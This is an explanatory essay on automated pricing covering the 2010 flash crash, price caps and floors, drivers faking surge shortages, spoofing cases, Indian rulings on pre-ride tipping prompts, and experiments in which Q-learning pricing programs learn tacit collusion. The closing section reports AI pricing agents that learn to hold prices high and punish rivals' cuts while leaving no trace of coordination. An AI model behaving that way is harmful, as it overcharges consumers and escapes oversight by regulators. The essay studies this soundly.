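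How software affects the cycle depends on its settings. If both shops can respond to price changes within a minute, undercutting is no longer profitable, and the price may hold steady at a high or low level. But a repricer that undercuts by £1 and returns to £60 whenever it reaches its lower limit will keep cycling for as long as it is switched on, whether or not that is profitable.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

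Automated prices swung sharply on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. That afternoon, with no important news, share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate's banking committee that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was already down 3.9% on the day by 2:42 p.m. In the next five minutes it fell another 573 points, to 9.16% below the previous day's close.

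Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within minutes, and Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000.

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, jointly wrote the official account, which came out on 30 September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Futures are contracts whose payout depends on a later price, and the most important that day was the E-mini, which follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall in price.

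A program did the selling, with instructions to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In calm markets, this is a sensible way to hide a large sale among other trades. On that day it created a feedback loop, because the program's sales set off more trading, which made it sell faster.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a minute and rarely hold much, were among the first buyers. They resold the contracts within seconds, often to each other, which added to the volume. If other traders exchanged 20,000 contracts a minute and each contract the program sold led to five trades in all, the program would start at 1,800 contracts a minute and climb to about 3,270 as its own sales raised the volume. At 12 trades per contract, its rate would grow without limit. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or roughly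 2,700 a minute.

By 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 buy orders were waiting in the E-mini, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and was almost back to its earlier level by 3:08.

Individual shares took longer to recover because the panic had spread to them by then. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

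Many people blamed the fast traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues checked this in *The Flash Crash*, using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. They identified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 did 34% of the trading on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

The team measured how the fast traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, and found no significant change in that relationship while the price was collapsing. These traders also did not build up unusual positions. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, compared with a sale of 75,000. Traditional market makers, who profit by standing ready to buy and sell, held at most 1,500, and their behaviour did change during the crash.

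This clears the fast traders of starting the crash, but the official report found that just before the pause they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell much further. Even on ordinary days they did little to cushion price moves. They accounted for 34% of the aggressive buying overall but 58% of it just before the price rose, so they were often taking offers that slower traders hadn't yet had time to change. Kirilenko and colleagues also had data only on completed trades, so they could not see which orders traders withdrew.

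The program's role is also disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's orders always waited for buyers and never sold to existing bids. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, used the fund's own records and found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best available price.

But they attribute the depth of the crash mainly to a breakdown in the links between markets. The same shares and indexes trade in several places, and arbitrageurs normally keep their prices together by buying where the price is low and selling where it is high. As INSEAD Knowledge describes the study, prices in different places drifted apart just before the crash, and the shares whose links broke first were the first to fall. A large seller in one place then had to sell to the few buyers there at a very low price.

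In 2015 the American authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he did not mean to carry out. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, reconstructed all the waiting orders to the millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused it, because orders so far from the current price had almost no measurable effect on later prices. The data fitted the official explanation of an uneasy market and one large, clumsy sale.

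Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that follows the same index as the E-mini, began to arrive late at about the moment the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the reports to be labelled late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because they couldn't trust their data, and come back once they could tell old prices from new ones. But heavy trading could equally have caused the delay, and Aldrich and colleagues call their observations "preliminary and tenuous". Nobody can rerun the crash, and the programs involved are secret, so the order of events is much more certain than any account of the causes.

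Other sudden swings have followed. Share prices fell sharply but briefly in 2013 after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. In October 2014, the prices of American government bonds shot up and then fell back.

### Brakes and what they cost

The most direct way to reduce price swings is to limit how far a price may move in one step. Ride-hailing apps do this, and Yu and colleagues give two reasons. Riders dislike erratic fares, and drivers need time to cross a city, so a fare that disappears before they arrive doesn't attract them.

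Such a limit makes a swing smaller but doesn't stop it. If the unstable rule with k = 0.11 starts at £12.20 and can change the fare by at most 50p per round, the fare falls to £10.20 in four rounds and then bounces between £9.76 and £10.26 indefinitely, which most riders would hardly notice. But the limit also slows the response when conditions really change. If a concert ends and the right fare jumps from £10 to £14, the software needs eight rounds to reach it, or 40 minutes at one adjustment every five minutes. In the first round, 80 requests have no driver.

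Smoothing is gentler, but its effect depends on what the software smooths. If the software makes only half of each calculated price change, k falls from 0.11 to 0.055 and the same unstable rule settles almost at once. If it instead averages its counts of riders and drivers over the last three rounds, it reacts partly to old data. The limit on k(b + d) then drops from 2 to 1.5, so the calm run in the table, where k(b + d) is 1.6, becomes unstable. Averaging the data to calm a jumpy price can easily make it worse. Making only part of each price change can also slow recovery. With k at 0.01, the shortage after a shock takes three rounds to halve.

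Minimum and maximum prices are the least harmful protection against a runaway like the one on Amazon. A limit of $500 would have stopped both booksellers without losing them a sale. In a market with real shortages, a maximum price does more harm. In the earlier example with 1,200 requests and 600 drivers, the market cleared at a multiplier of 1.59 with 756 rides. Under a cap of 1.3 there would be 923 requests but only 684 drivers, so 72 fewer rides would take place and 239 people would not get a car.

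A floor has the opposite drawback, because it leaves drivers idle and riders at home when the fare ought to be lower. But in the model of Yu and colleagues, a floor can remove the cycles that drivers create by going offline, because the fare never gets low enough to make waiting worthwhile. As a rule of thumb, they set the floor at the price where demand would be twice its level in the best steady state.

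Exchanges can go further and stop trading. The CME's pause deals with stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If the waiting stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent, the exchange halts trading for five seconds. Traders can enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no order is carried out until an auction sets the new price. This gives buyers time to see that the price has fallen too far.

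The pause seems to have worked in 2010, although Aldrich and colleagues wonder whether the labels on the late data contributed more to the recovery. The two explanations are compatible, because the pause may have allowed the data to catch up.

A halt in one market can also send sell orders to markets with fewer buyers. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, Procter & Gamble and 3M that afternoon, but according to CME Group, computers rerouted the orders to such markets and the prices kept falling. Accenture fell to one cent as a result. CME Group has an interest in the comparison, because its own futures had already started rising, but the recorded prices support its account.

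A halt across the whole market would have avoided this, but the fall of 9.16% was too small to trigger one under the rules then in force. The United States has since introduced price bands for individual shares that apply on every trading venue. Even a well-coordinated halt stops people who need to sell from doing so, and anyone who expects one has a reason to sell before it starts.

### Traders that react alike

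The worry about AI traders is that many of them will do the same thing at the same moment. The fare rule shows why that matters. It assumes that people buy less when the price rises, but some investors buy because the price is rising, which makes b negative. If b is −20 and d is 15, then b + d is −5 and each error is 1 + 5k times the last. The error grows for any positive k, so a smaller step only slows the growth. A few such investors do little harm, because others who buy when prices are low outweigh them. If most of the market runs on similar models with similar data, there may be too few of those other buyers to do so.

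The Bank of England has done much of the recent official work on this. In a 2025 paper, it warned that firms with similar models would take similar positions and make shocks bigger, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. That October, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

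In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In an April letter, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. It said it was running simulations to test whether AI agents would follow one another in a sell-off (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

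Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the subject at a conference of central bankers in Sintra in June. She was concerned about AI agents behaving identically rather than irrationally, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). By November, Hall was also warning that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

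The committee's latest view is in the Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. According to Business Quarter's summary, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the harm could occur even if every system did what its owner intended, and money could move so fast that banks and regulators would have little time to respond. That fairly describes 2010, when the fund's program followed its instructions exactly.

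The committee thinks the use of AI agents in the most important parts of finance is limited for now. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. (Firms could evidently give more than one answer.) So the warnings rest on theory, simulations and the record of older programs, not yet on a crash that AI agents caused.

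Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the Bank for International Settlements, is now putting AI agents in charge of portfolios in an artificial market to study how they behave together. Besides herding, well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who chase rising prices, according to research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein presented in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

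### Where automation steadies prices

AI might also make markets calmer. The Bank's 2025 paper said that better risk management, and strategies fitted to each investor, could reduce herding. This is plausible because investors with different strategies are less likely to sell at the same time, but it is not an established finding.

The evidence is better for older kinds of automation. On the three days before the 2010 crash, fast traders and market makers in the E-mini did about 45% of the trading while holding very little for long. They bought from sellers and sold to buyers who arrived at different times. Without them, an ordinary seller would have had to wait for a buyer or accept a lower price to find one.

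Arbitrage did even more during the crash itself. In the minutes before the low, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. Most of the excess was bought by a group that Kirilenko and colleagues call opportunistic traders, not by the high-frequency firms. These traders were probably selling shares at the same time, so they could buy this many contracts without losing much if prices fell further. Their buying supported the price of the E-mini, while their share sales spread part of the fall to the stock market.

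## Can people fake a shortage to push an automated price up?

In most of the price swings so far, the software was reacting to real buyers and sellers. But surge software counts only drivers whose apps are on, so drivers can fake a shortage by turning them off at the same time.

### What the law calls manipulation

Laws against market manipulation mainly cover financial markets and wholesale energy. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, a trader manipulates a market by giving a false or misleading signal about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument, or by holding its price at an artificial level. An order can count as manipulation even if no trade follows. Traders can defend themselves by showing that they had a legitimate reason and followed a practice the regulator accepts. A separate EU regulation, REMIT, applies much the same definition to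 wholesale electricity and gas. Its preamble gives the example of a company that misrepresents how much generating capacity is available.

American law puts more weight on the accused's state of mind than EU law does. In 1976 the Supreme Court described manipulation as intentional conduct designed to deceive investors by controlling or artificially affecting prices. Later rules for energy (2006) and futures (2011) also cover recklessness. In the EU, a regulator can fine a trader without proving intent, although criminal cases generally require it.

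A program that learns by trial and error might discover that placing orders and cancelling them raises its profit, without anyone having planned it. In the EU, the misleading signal could be enough for a fine, but the American authorities would have to show that a person intended it or recklessly ignored the risk.

Charging more is not manipulation in itself. If a kettle shop raises its price from £20 to £60, customers see the new price and can walk away. The same goes for workers who openly refuse a low offer. Yu and colleagues mention reports that couriers for the food delivery app DoorDash collectively declined every job paying less than $7. DoorDash could see that the couriers were available and didn't want the work at that price. Drivers who log off and wait for the fare to rise give the app a false signal about how many drivers are available.

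None of these laws covers taxi rides. Drivers who fake a shortage may break the platform's rules, and an agreement between independent sellers to hold back supply can raise questions under competition law, but no financial regulator will pursue them. The legal definition of manipulation is still a good way to judge what the drivers are doing.

### Drivers at Reagan National Airport

In 2019 Sam Sweeney of WJLA, a Washington television station, reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were creating surges several times a night. According to the report, which Yu and colleagues quote, the drivers all switched off their apps for a minute or two, so the software found no cars and raised the fare. Once the fare was high enough, they switched the apps back on and took passengers.

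Drivers can fake a shortage more easily at an airport, because they wait close together, can agree on when to log off, and can look up when planes land. Drivers elsewhere have proposed the same tactic. On a London forum in 2015, one wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge", and in 2016 a driver in Los Angeles suggested taking turns holding a sign at the airport entrance telling others to stay offline until the multiplier reached 2.5. These posts show that drivers wanted to fake shortages, but not how often they succeeded.

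### Two drivers and one app

Schröder and colleagues used a game with two drivers to work out when faking a shortage is profitable. On average, D passengers want a ride, where D is between 1 and 2. As in their simplest model, the app adds a surge fee equal to a fixed maximum times the share of passengers without a driver.

Suppose the base fare is $10, the maximum surge fee is $20 and D = 1.5. If both drivers stay online, there is no shortage and the fare is $10. Each driver then has a 75% chance of getting a passenger and earns $7.50 on average.

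If one driver goes offline, the app finds one driver for 1.5 passengers. A third of the passengers have no driver, so the surge fee is $6.67 and the fare is $16.67. The driver who stayed online is certain to get a passenger and earns $16.67. The other driver comes back online and gets the remaining demand, which is half a passenger on average, so they earn an average of $8.33.

If both drivers go offline, the surge fee reaches its maximum and the fare is $30. They then come back online, share the passengers as before and earn $22.50 each. The table gives one driver's average earnings in this case and in a second case with lower demand.

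| Demand | This driver | Other driver stays online | Other driver goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | stays online | $7.50 | $16.67 |
| 1.5 | goes offline | $8.33 | $22.50 |
| 1.2 | stays online | $6.00 | $13.33 |
| 1.2 | goes offline | $2.67 | $18.00 |

At a demand of 1.5, a driver earns more by going offline, whatever the other does, so the two need no agreement. At 1.2, going offline earns more only if the other driver does the same, because a driver who goes offline alone returns to find just a fifth of a passenger left. Both would still like the fare to reach $18, but each has to trust the other to go offline too. That trust is much easier for drivers who can see and talk to each other while they wait. With these fares, going offline alone becomes worthwhile at a demand of about 1.45.

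The result depends on the game's assumption that returning drivers can accept a passenger at the high fare before the software registers that they are back. If the fare fell to $10 as soon as they reappeared, a driver who went offline alone at a demand of 1.5 would earn $5 instead of $7.50, and two drivers who did it together would gain nothing.

Schröder and colleagues also simulated an airport with 160 drivers and two ride requests a minute. Outside the rush hour a round trip takes half an hour, so about 60 drivers are busy and 100 are waiting. The simulated app adds a surge fee only when fewer than 60 are waiting, so more than 40 drivers have to switch off before the fare rises. In the rush hour a round trip takes an hour, so far fewer drivers are waiting and the fare surges even if nobody switches off. The simulation produced long surges during commuting hours and short spikes at other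 times, much like the real fares at Reagan National. However, the simulated drivers follow the strategy that earns the group the most, so the simulation shows what cooperation would look like but not how often real drivers cooperate.

### Reading manipulation from prices

To look for the same pattern elsewhere, the team recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates between 31 May and 25 June 2019. They requested a new estimate every 2 to 30 seconds for each of 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. Of these routes, 63 started at airports, 23 at convention centres, 12 at train stations and 39 elsewhere in cities.

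The researchers could not see how many drivers were online, so they subtracted the base fare, which depends on the trip's distance and duration, from the price and treated the rest as the surge fee. At Reagan National, this fee jumped repeatedly between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., when traffic was light and the base fare was steady. The jumps had no apparent correlation with the number of seats on planes that had just landed, which the researchers used to estimate demand, even when they allowed for a delay between landing and booking.

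They then separated each route's minute-by-minute price changes into slow ones, caused by traffic, and fast ones, caused by surges. Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai had strong, frequent surges like those at Reagan National. San Francisco had strong but infrequent surges, and the airports in Brussels and Johannesburg had no significant surges.

Similar prices don't prove that drivers in Warsaw or Chennai were doing the same thing, because a price record doesn't show whether requests rose or the number of drivers fell. Forty passengers leaving a station at once can cause the same spike as forty drivers logging off. The software can also produce repeated swings by itself if it overreacts to small shortages. The count of aircraft seats, which was available only for airports, is a rough measure of demand for Ubers.

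Schröder and colleagues accept that the similarity is not direct evidence of manipulation, but they consider it the likely explanation because drivers everywhere face the same incentive. That seems too confident for the other cities. At Reagan National, a reporter had described what the drivers did. Without such a report, only the platform's record of when drivers logged on and off could settle the question.

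### When the trick costs drivers money

In the two-driver game, drivers earn more if they both go offline. Yu and colleagues reached a conclusion less favourable to drivers. In their model, riders and drivers keep arriving in a neighbourhood, as they do near bars at closing time. The app matches each rider with the nearest online driver, ignores offline drivers waiting nearby, and changes the price gradually.

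Drivers in this model go offline when the price drops below one level and come back when it rises above another. While they are offline, the price climbs and more drivers gather. When they return, the large number of available cars pushes the price down until they leave again. Yu and colleagues proved that this cycle can be an equilibrium, meaning no driver gains by deviating from it alone.

They also proved that if the market is dense enough, drivers earn less in total under any stable cycle of this kind than they would at the best steady price. For example, suppose ten drivers arrive every minute, and the steady price attracts ten riders a minute. If the drivers are offline half the time, they have to serve 20 riders a minute in the other half, or the number of waiting drivers will keep growing. The price has to fall far enough to attract that many riders. A few drivers get high fares just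 after they return, but many others get less than the steady price, and all of them spend more time waiting.

Riders as a group may even gain, because those who get a car can pay less on average. But people who need a ride while the drivers are offline may not be able to get one at any price.

The two models differ mainly in what happens to passengers during the outage. In the two-driver game, the passengers are still there when the drivers come back. In Yu and colleagues' model, anyone who finds no driver is lost, and the drivers later have to attract new riders with lower prices. The drivers at Reagan National reportedly switched off for only a minute or two, so they probably lost few passengers. Their case seems closer to the two-driver game. A group that stays offline for 20 minutes is more likely to end up worse off.

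### Caps and floors

Limiting the surge reduces the reward for faking a shortage, and a cap followed the first reports from Reagan National. But Schröder and colleagues doubt that caps work, and warn that they can make things worse if passengers are very sensitive to price.

In the two-driver game with a demand of 1.5, lowering the maximum surge fee from $20 to $5 removes the incentive to fake a shortage, because each driver then earns more by staying online whatever the other does. If the other driver stays online, staying online earns $7.50 and going offline earns $5.83. If the other driver goes offline, staying online earns $11.67 and going offline too earns $11.25.

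Now suppose D is 2 at the base fare, and 3% of passengers give up for every dollar of surge. With a maximum surge of $20, a driver who goes offline alone pushes the fare to $20, but only 1.4 passengers are willing to travel. The driver earns 0.4 × $20 = $8, less than the $10 from staying online. With a maximum surge of $5, the fare rises only to $12.50 and 1.85 passengers remain, so the driver earns $10.63. With the $5 maximum, going offline also earns slightly more than staying online if the other driver goes offline ($12.75 against $12.50). The lower cap makes the trick profitable because fewer passengers give up.

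Yu and colleagues recommend a price floor instead, set where demand would be twice its best steady level. If the elasticity of demand is 1, the floor is half the steady price, with both prices excluding the part of the fare that covers the driver's trip costs. They show that, in suitable market conditions, a floor rules out every stable cycle.

A minimum fare is less effective in the two-driver game. At a demand of 1.5, a $15 minimum raises each driver's earnings to $11.25 if both stay online, so neither would go offline alone for $8.33. But two drivers acting together would still make $22.50 each. A minimum fare can therefore remove one driver's incentive to go offline alone without stopping a group that has already agreed to do it.

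Schröder and colleagues also suggest shared rides, which would serve the same passengers with fewer cars, and better public transport. Both make it riskier to go offline, because fewer passengers are left for a driver who returns late. An airport could address the problem more directly by counting the cars in its waiting area instead of the drivers who are online.

### Power stations that stay off

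Electricity companies have a similar opportunity. In many wholesale markets, all generators receive the price of the most expensive power station needed to meet demand. Suppose a company can produce 1,000 megawatts at a cost of £40 per megawatt-hour and the price is £50. Its profit is £10,000 an hour. If it shuts down 200 megawatts and the grid has to turn to a station that charges £70, the company sells only 800 megawatts but its profit rises to £24,000 an hour. The shutdown would increase its profit at any new price above £52.50.

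A company that shuts a power station to raise the price loses some sales, unlike a driver who logs back on in time to get the surge price. Withholding is therefore profitable only if the company has enough other stations running to benefit from the higher price. It is also hard to prove, because power stations do break down and a company may have a good reason for shutting one.

It is easier to prove that a company misled the grid operator. In April 2020 Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, announced that the power generator InterGen would pay about £37 million for breaking the REMIT rules in 2016. InterGen had sent the grid operator misleading data about how much its power stations would generate at the evening peak. The operator expected a shortfall and paid high prices to have the stations run. This closely resembles the airport trick, since the capacity was available all along.

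### Orders that nobody means to fill

In financial markets, people can fake demand as well as supply. Many trading programs read the order book, the list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. If far more people are waiting to buy than to sell, the price will probably rise, so the programs raise their own bids.

Spoofing creates a false appearance of supply or demand with orders the trader plans to cancel. Suppose a trader wants to sell ten contracts and the best bid is $100. The trader offers the ten contracts at $100.05, then places orders to buy several hundred at just under $100. Other programs detect the apparent demand and raise their bids until one of them buys the ten contracts. The trader cancels the large orders, and can then do the reverse to buy the contracts back at a lower price. Since 2010, American law has expressly banned bids and offers made with the intent to cancel them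 before execution. The authorities later accused Navinder Sarao of spoofing in connection with that year's crash.

In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader from New Jersey, who became the first person found guilty by an American jury under the ban on spoofing. In 2011 his software had placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. He made about $1.4 million in under three months and was sentenced to three years in prison.

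Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so the prosecution had to show what Coscia intended when he placed his. The programmer who wrote the software testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. The trading records supported this. About 36% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago exchange went through, but only 0.08% of the large ones, according to the appeal court that upheld his conviction in 2017. Prosecutors could make this comparison because exchanges can trace each order to an account. Outsiders who study surge fares have no comparable records.

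### Apps that ask riders for more

Platforms can also mislead their customers. India's regulators spent much of 2026 on a case in which several Indian ride-hailing apps asked riders for a "tip" while still looking for a driver, and suggested that tipping would help them get a car.

The Ministry of Road Transport & Highways' *Compliance with Clause 14.15 of the Motor Vehicle Aggregator Guidelines, 2025* (2026), sent to all the platforms on 11 August, told them to remove any prompt, add-on or payment option which suggests that extra money could bring a car sooner. It reminded them that the guidelines, which also limit surge fares, allow an app to show a tipping option only after the journey ends and require that the driver receive the whole tip. The Pioneer's *Govt orders Ola, Uber, Rapido, InDrive to remove advance tipping features* (2026) reports that riders at busy times or in bad weather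 had often paid an extra ₹10 to ₹100 to get a ride accepted.

The letter covers such a prompt even when the claim is true, so it goes further than a ban on deception. A rider who would happily pay ₹30 more for a quick ride can no longer say so through the app.

On 15 September the Central Consumer Protection Authority (CCPA) fined the company behind Rapido, a taxi and motorbike-taxi app, ₹10 lakh (one million rupees). According to IANS's *CCPA fines Rapido Rs 10 lakh for misleading prompts, dark patterns* (2026), the app quoted a fare and took the booking, then told the rider that drivers, whom Rapido calls captains, were not accepting that price. One message read, "Captains aren't accepting at Rs 60. Try adding +10, +20, +30". The app's price slider showed a green message when the rider raised the fare and red or orange warnings when the rider lowered it, and it allowed larger increases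 than decreases.

The CCPA held that the prompts gave riders the false impression that paying more would improve their chance of a quick ride, and made them afraid of losing a ride they had already booked. It classed this as "confirm shaming", which Indian guidelines prohibit as a dark pattern, an interface design that pushes people into choices they might not otherwise make. Thyagarajan's *Pre-ride tipping for cabs, autos under CCPA scanner* reports that the CCPA also called advance tips "legally untenable" in its order, because people normally tip after they have judged the service. The CCPA warned that riders who could not or would not pay extra might get lower priority.

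Nidhi Khare, who heads the authority, said riders had complained to a national helpline that they were led to believe they might not get a car without a tip (IANS, *Cab aggregators ordered to discontinue advance tipping option before ride booking*, 2026). These findings concern the effect of paying more, not whether drivers had refused ₹60 in any particular case. Answering that would require Rapido's records of offers and refusals.

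The authority closed a parallel case against a smaller app, Namma Yatri, which had removed its prompt before the formal notice arrived and later dropped the extra fare. Namma Yatri estimated that this cost it ₹50 crore (500 million rupees) in revenue while its competitors continued the practice. That is 500 times the fine on Rapido, so a fine of this size is unlikely to deter anyone by itself.

The CCPA's next case was against Ola, one of India's largest ride-hailing companies, which it also fined ₹10 lakh on 10 November. Ola had renamed its "tip" an "add-on" without changing how it worked, according to Governance Now's *₹10 lakh penalty on Ola for pre-ride 'tip' feature* (2026). Ola argued that the money went entirely to drivers and encouraged them to accept unattractive rides, such as those with a long drive to the pickup. The authority responded with Ola's own data, which showed that drivers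 in Delhi accepted about 32% of requests with an add-on and 68% of those without. In Bengaluru the figures were 39% and 68%, according to Thyagarajan's *Ola's extra pay for faster rides feature doesn't work*.

The add-on may still help despite those numbers. Riders are most likely to offer more when no driver has accepted, so the requests with an add-on probably include most of the unattractive ones. If drivers accepted only 20% of such requests at the normal fare and 32% with the extra money, the add-on would help a great deal, but the data would still show 32% against 68%. TaxGuru's *Namma Yatri Case* (2026) reports that Namma Yatri's rides with extra fare had longer average pickup times as well as lower acceptance, which fits this explanation. But Ola hasn't shown that the money helps, and it weakened its case by telling the authority that tips do not affect how it assigns rides.

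Ola appealed, and on 1 December the National Consumer Disputes Redressal Commission suspended the order on condition that Ola deposit the ₹10 lakh within a month. The ministry's August letter is a separate instruction. Tripathi reports in *NCDRC grants relief to Ola* that the company told the commission only about 10% of its users choose the add-on. The commission said the main question was whether the add-on is a deceptive nudge or a useful option, and told Ola to submit data on its impact before the next hearing on 4 March 2027. The most useful data would come from a trial that offered the add-on to a random half of the riders whose requests had gone unanswered for a few minutes and compared how many in each half got a car.

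## Can separate pricing programs learn to keep prices high?

The drivers at Reagan National Airport could agree face to face on when to log off, but rival sellers' pricing programs usually have no information except the prices they can see. Whether they can still keep prices high depends on whether a seller has a reason not to undercut its rivals.

### When a threat is enough

In the kettle example, each shop earns £800 a week at £60, and one that drops to £59 earns £1,599 that week. Suppose the other shop responds by selling at its cost of £20 from then on. Both shops then earn nothing. The threat to do this is believable because neither shop can then do better by changing its price alone. A shop that charges more sells nothing, and a shop that charges less loses money on every kettle.

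The threat works only if the shops care enough about later weeks. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a pound earned next week. A shop that leaves its price at £60 earns 800 + 800δ + 800δ² and so on, which adds up to 800/(1 − δ). A shop that cuts earns £1,599 once. So nobody cuts if

800/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,599

which holds when δ is about 0.5 or more. If n shops share the £1,600, the threshold is about 1 − 1/n, or 0.67 for three shops and 0.9 for ten. Slow reactions raise it too. If the rival takes ten weeks to notice the cut, δ has to be at least 0.93.

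A price war of two weeks at £20, followed by a return to £60, is enough to deter undercutting if δ is above 0.62. At ordinary interest rates a pound next week is worth more than 99p today, so δ is above 0.99 and impatience rarely stops collusion by itself. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes makes impatience even less of an obstacle.

Finding a common price is harder, because the same threat can hold the price at £40 or £30, and selling at £20 for ever is also stable. Two shops that can't talk have to work out from each other's moves which price to keep to and what counts as a cut. Many economists call a high price collusive only if a scheme like this keeps it high by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts.

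### Learning from a table

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs could discover, by trial and error, a scheme for keeping prices high. Most of the current debate starts from their experiment.

They simulated two firms that each sell one product at a cost of 1 per unit. Customers buy from one firm or the other, or buy nothing. The first firm's sales are

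q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and the second firm's follow the same formula with the prices swapped. The products are similar but not identical, so the competitive price, about 1.47, is above cost. The monopoly price is about 1.92. Each firm earns 0.223 a round at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

Each program could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. It remembered only the two prices of the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations with 15 choices in each, so the program kept a table of 3,375 cells. Each cell holds a value, Q, which estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program corrects one cell:

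new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

In the kettle example, earning £800 a week for good at a price of £60 has a long-run value of £16,000 when δ is 0.95. Suppose both shops charged £60 last week, and the program's cell for charging £59 this week also stands at £16,000. The program tries £59 and earns £1,599. If the rival ignores the cut, so the new situation is still worth £16,000, the cell rises to £16,120 and the program will cut again. If the rival retaliates and the new situation is worth only £13,000, the cell falls to £15,692 and the program, which has not been told what a rival is, goes back to £60.

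Each program also sometimes picks a price at random. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price was 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. The researchers stopped a run once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They did 1,000 runs for each set of values.

They measured the outcome with a profit index:

index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

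It is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. In the main experiment the average was 85%, so each firm earned about 0.32 a round instead of 0.223. The index stayed between 70% and 90% for all the learning rates and rates of experimentation that the team tried. Changes to the market reduced it by varying amounts:

| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
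| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies at random (larger shocks) | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| Programs care little about later profit (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The figures for three and four firms are surprising because, in early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common between two sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four or more. Later experiments, however, have found more of it.

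The last row is the table's best evidence that something like collusion was going on. Impatient sellers should not be able to collude, and these programs hardly colluded. Up to 12 percentage points of their 16% could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest price on the list. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, also priced almost competitively.

### The forced price cut

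Calvano and colleagues then tested directly for the punishment. After prices had settled, they forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, at the price that would earn it the most in that round. Then they let both programs return to their learned strategies.

When one program was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own in the next round. Where both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of the runs, the forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit, typically by 3–4%.

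After a small price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering. The team argued that this was consistent with punishment, because a system simply drifting back to its resting point wouldn't go lower first. They also noted that the programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action", since they neither communicate nor follow any instruction to collude.

### Eight years of practice

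Training takes a long time. With mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which is eight years at one price every five minutes and more than 2,300 years at one price a day. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) reports an average of over two million rounds and concludes that learning in a live market is probably not feasible.

Firms could first train their programs in a simulation, which takes a few seconds of computing. But a program trained against one opponent may do poorly against another. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing programs from different runs. The profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the new partners adapted to each other. This still took tens of thousands of rounds, though that was less than a tenth of the original training time.

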